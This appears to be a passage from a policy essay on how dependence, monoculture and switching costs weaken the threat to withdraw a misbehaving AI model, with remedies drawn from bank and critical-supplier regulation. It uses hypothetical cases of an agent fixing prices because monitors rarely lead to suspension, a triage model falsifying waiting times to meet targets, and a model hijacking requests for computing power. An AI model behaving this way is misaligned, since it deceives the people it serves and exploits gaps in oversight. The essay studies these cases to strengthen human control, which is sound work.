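Suppose a company's purchasing agent could raise its score by 10 by fixing prices with another company's agent. Monitors would catch it half the time, and a suspension would lower its score by 40. If the operator always suspends the agent when it is caught, the expected loss is 20 and the agent obeys. But if the company's warehouse would stop without the agent, the operator might suspend it only one time in ten when it is caught. The expected loss is then 2, and the agent does better by fixing prices. A longer suspension may not help, because it would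 do more damage to the warehouse and the operator would be even less willing to impose it.

Even if the agent understands none of this, training it in conditions where suspensions rarely follow misconduct will reward the misconduct.

Some AI agents may not change their behaviour even when they are penalised. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. Its instructions told it to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than something to avoid. Because of those instructions, the case is weak evidence about agents in general. The study also notes that courts, contracts and regulation still apply to the organisations that run agents. Those organisations do respond to penalties, so it matters whether they expect a harmful model to be withdrawn, even if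 the model is indifferent.

### How dependence could protect a model

Dependence on AI can grow out of ordinary business decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that let AI make more decisions, because AI will eventually decide faster and often better. They expect governments to feel similar pressure from rival states.

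The alternatives to AI then disappear, as firms stop training staff for work they expect AI to take over and individuals stop learning it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It starts before AI can do the whole job and makes the switch to AI harder to avoid. Firms also have little reason to maintain software that a model has replaced.

Withdrawing the model can eventually do more harm than its misconduct. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to decide which patients doctors see first, and discovers that the model has been recording false waiting times to meet its targets. Withdrawing it would bring benefits (D + R) of $20 million, but each day without a substitute would do $1 million of harm. In the first year, the nurses who used to do this work could take over within five days, so H is $5 million and the group withdraws the model. Five years later, most of those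 nurses have left, and training others would take 60 days. H is now $60 million, so the group keeps the model, although the misconduct is the same.

O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that companies might be less willing to withdraw AI models that many products used, and that the problem might get worse as models spread to more users and more sensitive tasks. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators might then press a developer to keep its model running. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it.

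*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds that people in charge may not take a system offline even when they see the need to. They may fear losing revenue or disrupting infrastructure, or they may want to protect powerful investors or their own reputations. A new manager with no stake in the project could overcome the last two obstacles, but would face the same disruption.

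The argument is weaker for any particular model than for AI as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with people losing influence over the economy, culture and government, and they describe dependence on AI in general. If the hospital group can switch to a rival model in three days, H is only $3 million, however few nurses are left. Lost skills therefore matter most when all available models have the same fault, or when officials want to stop using AI for a task altogether. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026, it faced only the easier case, because it switched to other companies' models.

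When customers can easily switch to another model, a regulator's threat is more credible, but the developer may be less willing to act on its own. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer that withdraws a model may lose customers to less cautious competitors. A developer may therefore be most reluctant to withdraw a model when doing so would harm its customers least, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to developers.

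There are few measurements of how long real organisations take to switch, so it is hard to tell how many are in the hospital group's position after five years.

### How far the comparison with banks holds

Resolution can remove a bank's owners and managers while keeping its services running. A misbehaving model can't be separated from its service in this way, because the same software produces both the false waiting times and the useful decisions. Withdrawing it would stop both. Officials could instead replace the owners of the company that developed it, but the model would still produce false waiting times.

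In other ways a model is easier to replace than a bank. A rival can run as many copies of its own model as its processors can handle, whereas a bank that takes over another also takes on its loans, debts and lawsuits. The hospital group may also be able to return to an earlier version of the same model.

Retraining has no real equivalent in banking. A developer can change a model's behaviour, compare the old and new versions on the same thousand cases, and then return the model to the same customers. Officials can replace a bank's managers, but they cannot test the new managers on last year's decisions, and those managers inherit the old staff and habits.

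However, an earlier version may have the same fault. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a developer shuts down a model that has been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, and refuses to restore earlier versions until it knows whether they could do the same. An earlier version can also break customers' software, for instance if it cannot handle such long documents. Retraining takes time and may change behaviour that users rely on, and someone has to check that it has removed the fault. Unless there is a substitute, the hospital group must use the faulty model in the meantime or do without.

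A single model is probably easier to punish than a giant bank if a sound substitute exists and has the capacity to serve the model's users.

### When many users share one model

Punishing an AI system is harder when many organisations rely on the same model, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) warns that a whole industry can build its services on the same few models without any firm being able to see the shared dependence or fix it alone.

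Suppose that ten hospital groups like the first one use the same model, and that a rival has enough spare processors for only five of them. If one group has to switch, the harm (H) is $3 million and the benefit is $20 million. If officials order all ten to stop using the model at once, five can switch in three days, but the other five need 60 days to train staff. H is then $315 million (5 × 3 + 5 × 60) and the benefit is $200 million, so officials leave the model in place everywhere. As with banks that expect rescue only if they fail together, a hospital group that wants to avoid interruptions has a reason to choose the model everyone else uses.

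Sharing a model also spreads its faults. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents built on similar models may settle on the same strategies even if the firms using them never collude. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses a group of financial firms whose agents all depend on one supplier, such as a model provider. The supplier becomes a more valuable target as more firms depend on it, and beyond a certain number of firms, a rational attacker concentrates on the supplier instead of the individual firms. The analysis uses illustrative numbers, so it cannot show whether real financial firms have reached that point, but it suggests that the models officials are most likely to need to withdraw quickly may also be the hardest to withdraw.

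An advantage of sharing one model is that the developer can correct it for everybody at once, whereas ten models with different faults would need ten corrections. Retraining a widely shared model or removing one of its features is therefore a much more credible response than withdrawing it.

### Fallbacks, second suppliers and staged withdrawal

Officials can make a threat to withdraw a model more credible by reducing the daily harm its absence would cause or by shortening that absence. Perez proposes a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a defined minimum of essential services running when an AI system is interrupted. These services could include sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments and maintaining the water supply. He finds no such duty in existing AI laws or emergency planning rules. He would also require the supervising authority to have its own fallback,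 so that it does not depend on the systems it may have to stop.

If a minimum service cut the hospital group's harm from $1 million a day to $200,000, 60 days without the model would cost $12 million, and the threat to withdraw it would be credible again. But keeping 20 trained people available as a fallback might cost $2 million a year. If the group needed them once in 20 years, it would spend $40 million to avoid $48 million of harm, but if it needed them only once in 30 years, it would spend $60 million, more than it saved. The case for a fallback is stronger if the same people can also help during power cuts and cyberattacks, or if the credible threat makes developers more careful.

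Competition will discourage hospitals from paying for this voluntarily, which is an argument for requiring all of them to do so. They would also need to practise switching over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends tested switchover procedures, independent fallback systems and people who still have the necessary skills. The hospital group could turn the model off for one day every three months. At $200,000 a day, this would do $800,000 of harm a year, but managers would find out whether the fallback worked.

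A second model is probably cheaper to keep ready than a second workforce. The group would have to adapt its software to both models, and it could give the second one a tenth of the work to check that it can do the job. A reserve model offers little protection if it has the same fault as the main one or runs in the same data centres, or if all ten groups chose the same reserve. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests financial support for new AI developers, along with obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance. This support would create more substitutes, probably at taxpayers' expense.

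Staged withdrawal costs less but leaves the faulty model running for longer. In the example of the ten hospital groups, five could switch immediately and the other five could keep the model until the rival added processors. H would fall from $315 million to $30 million, because each group would lose only three days. But if the processors took two months to arrive, the other five would keep recording false waiting times until then.

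O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could exempt safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, from some restrictions. Exemptions would avoid the most dangerous interruptions but keep the model running where a fault could do the most damage. In another of their scenarios, the developer decides against exemptions because attackers could break into the exempt customers' accounts. Perez would require a delay before certain irreversible actions, for example by holding a payment before it settles. The delay would make a slow withdrawal safer because people could catch some of the model's mistakes in time.

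Developers also need contracts that let them interrupt the service. A developer that has guaranteed near-constant availability may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend emergency exceptions to such guarantees.

Perez describes two American bills that address the harm a shutdown could cause. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, which reached Congress in July 2026 and has not become law, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring a way to move users to a backup system or an earlier version. Weighing the harm makes sense, but without working backups, the developers whose models are hardest to replace will have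 the best argument for keeping those models running.

### Rules for critical suppliers to finance

Financial regulators already have rules for technology suppliers that many firms depend on. They introduced these rules mainly because cloud computing is concentrated among a few suppliers. In October 2025, a major cloud outage affected numerous financial firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*.

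Under the European Union's *DORA regulation* (2022), an overseer can make recommendations to a critical supplier, which has 60 days to accept them or explain its refusal. If serious risks remain, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the supplier's service or end their contracts. Before deciding, the authorities must consider whether this would endanger the firms' operations, and they must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. The regulation also requires firms to have exit strategies for services that support critical functions, and to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business.

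The credibility of a suspension order depends on those exit plans. If they work, H is small. If the banks cannot carry them out, the authorities will probably conclude that suspension is too dangerous, just as the banking regulators in the HSBC case feared the effects of a guilty plea. A plan that would work for one bank can also fail if fifty banks all intend to move to the same rival.

European supervisors had designated 19 critical suppliers by mid-2026, according to the law firm Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*. Britain's Treasury can designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. In July 2026 it designated the first four, Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google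 and Microsoft. It added five more in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also supply AI models, but regulators oversee a designated company's services only if they matter to the whole financial system. A model that many banks use could therefore be outside the rules even if the data centre it runs in is covered. *The AI Resilience Gap* predicts that the Treasury will designate major AI providers too.

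Designation publicly confirms that a supplier is hard to do without, so customers may conclude that officials would never suspend it and prepare less for a suspension. But the Treasury can also remove a designation, and regulators could make removal the goal, since a supplier whose customers can all leave within a week might no longer threaten financial stability.

In November 2026 the British regulators asked for views on how to recover the cost of overseeing cloud providers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). If they charge the providers, banks and their customers will probably bear part of the cost through higher prices. Exit plans that work may well cost the banks more than the oversight does.

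Parliament's Treasury Committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. If such a test required banks to work without their main model for a day, regulators could see which services failed and how long they took to recover. This would give regulators an estimate of H before they had to decide whether to withdraw a model.
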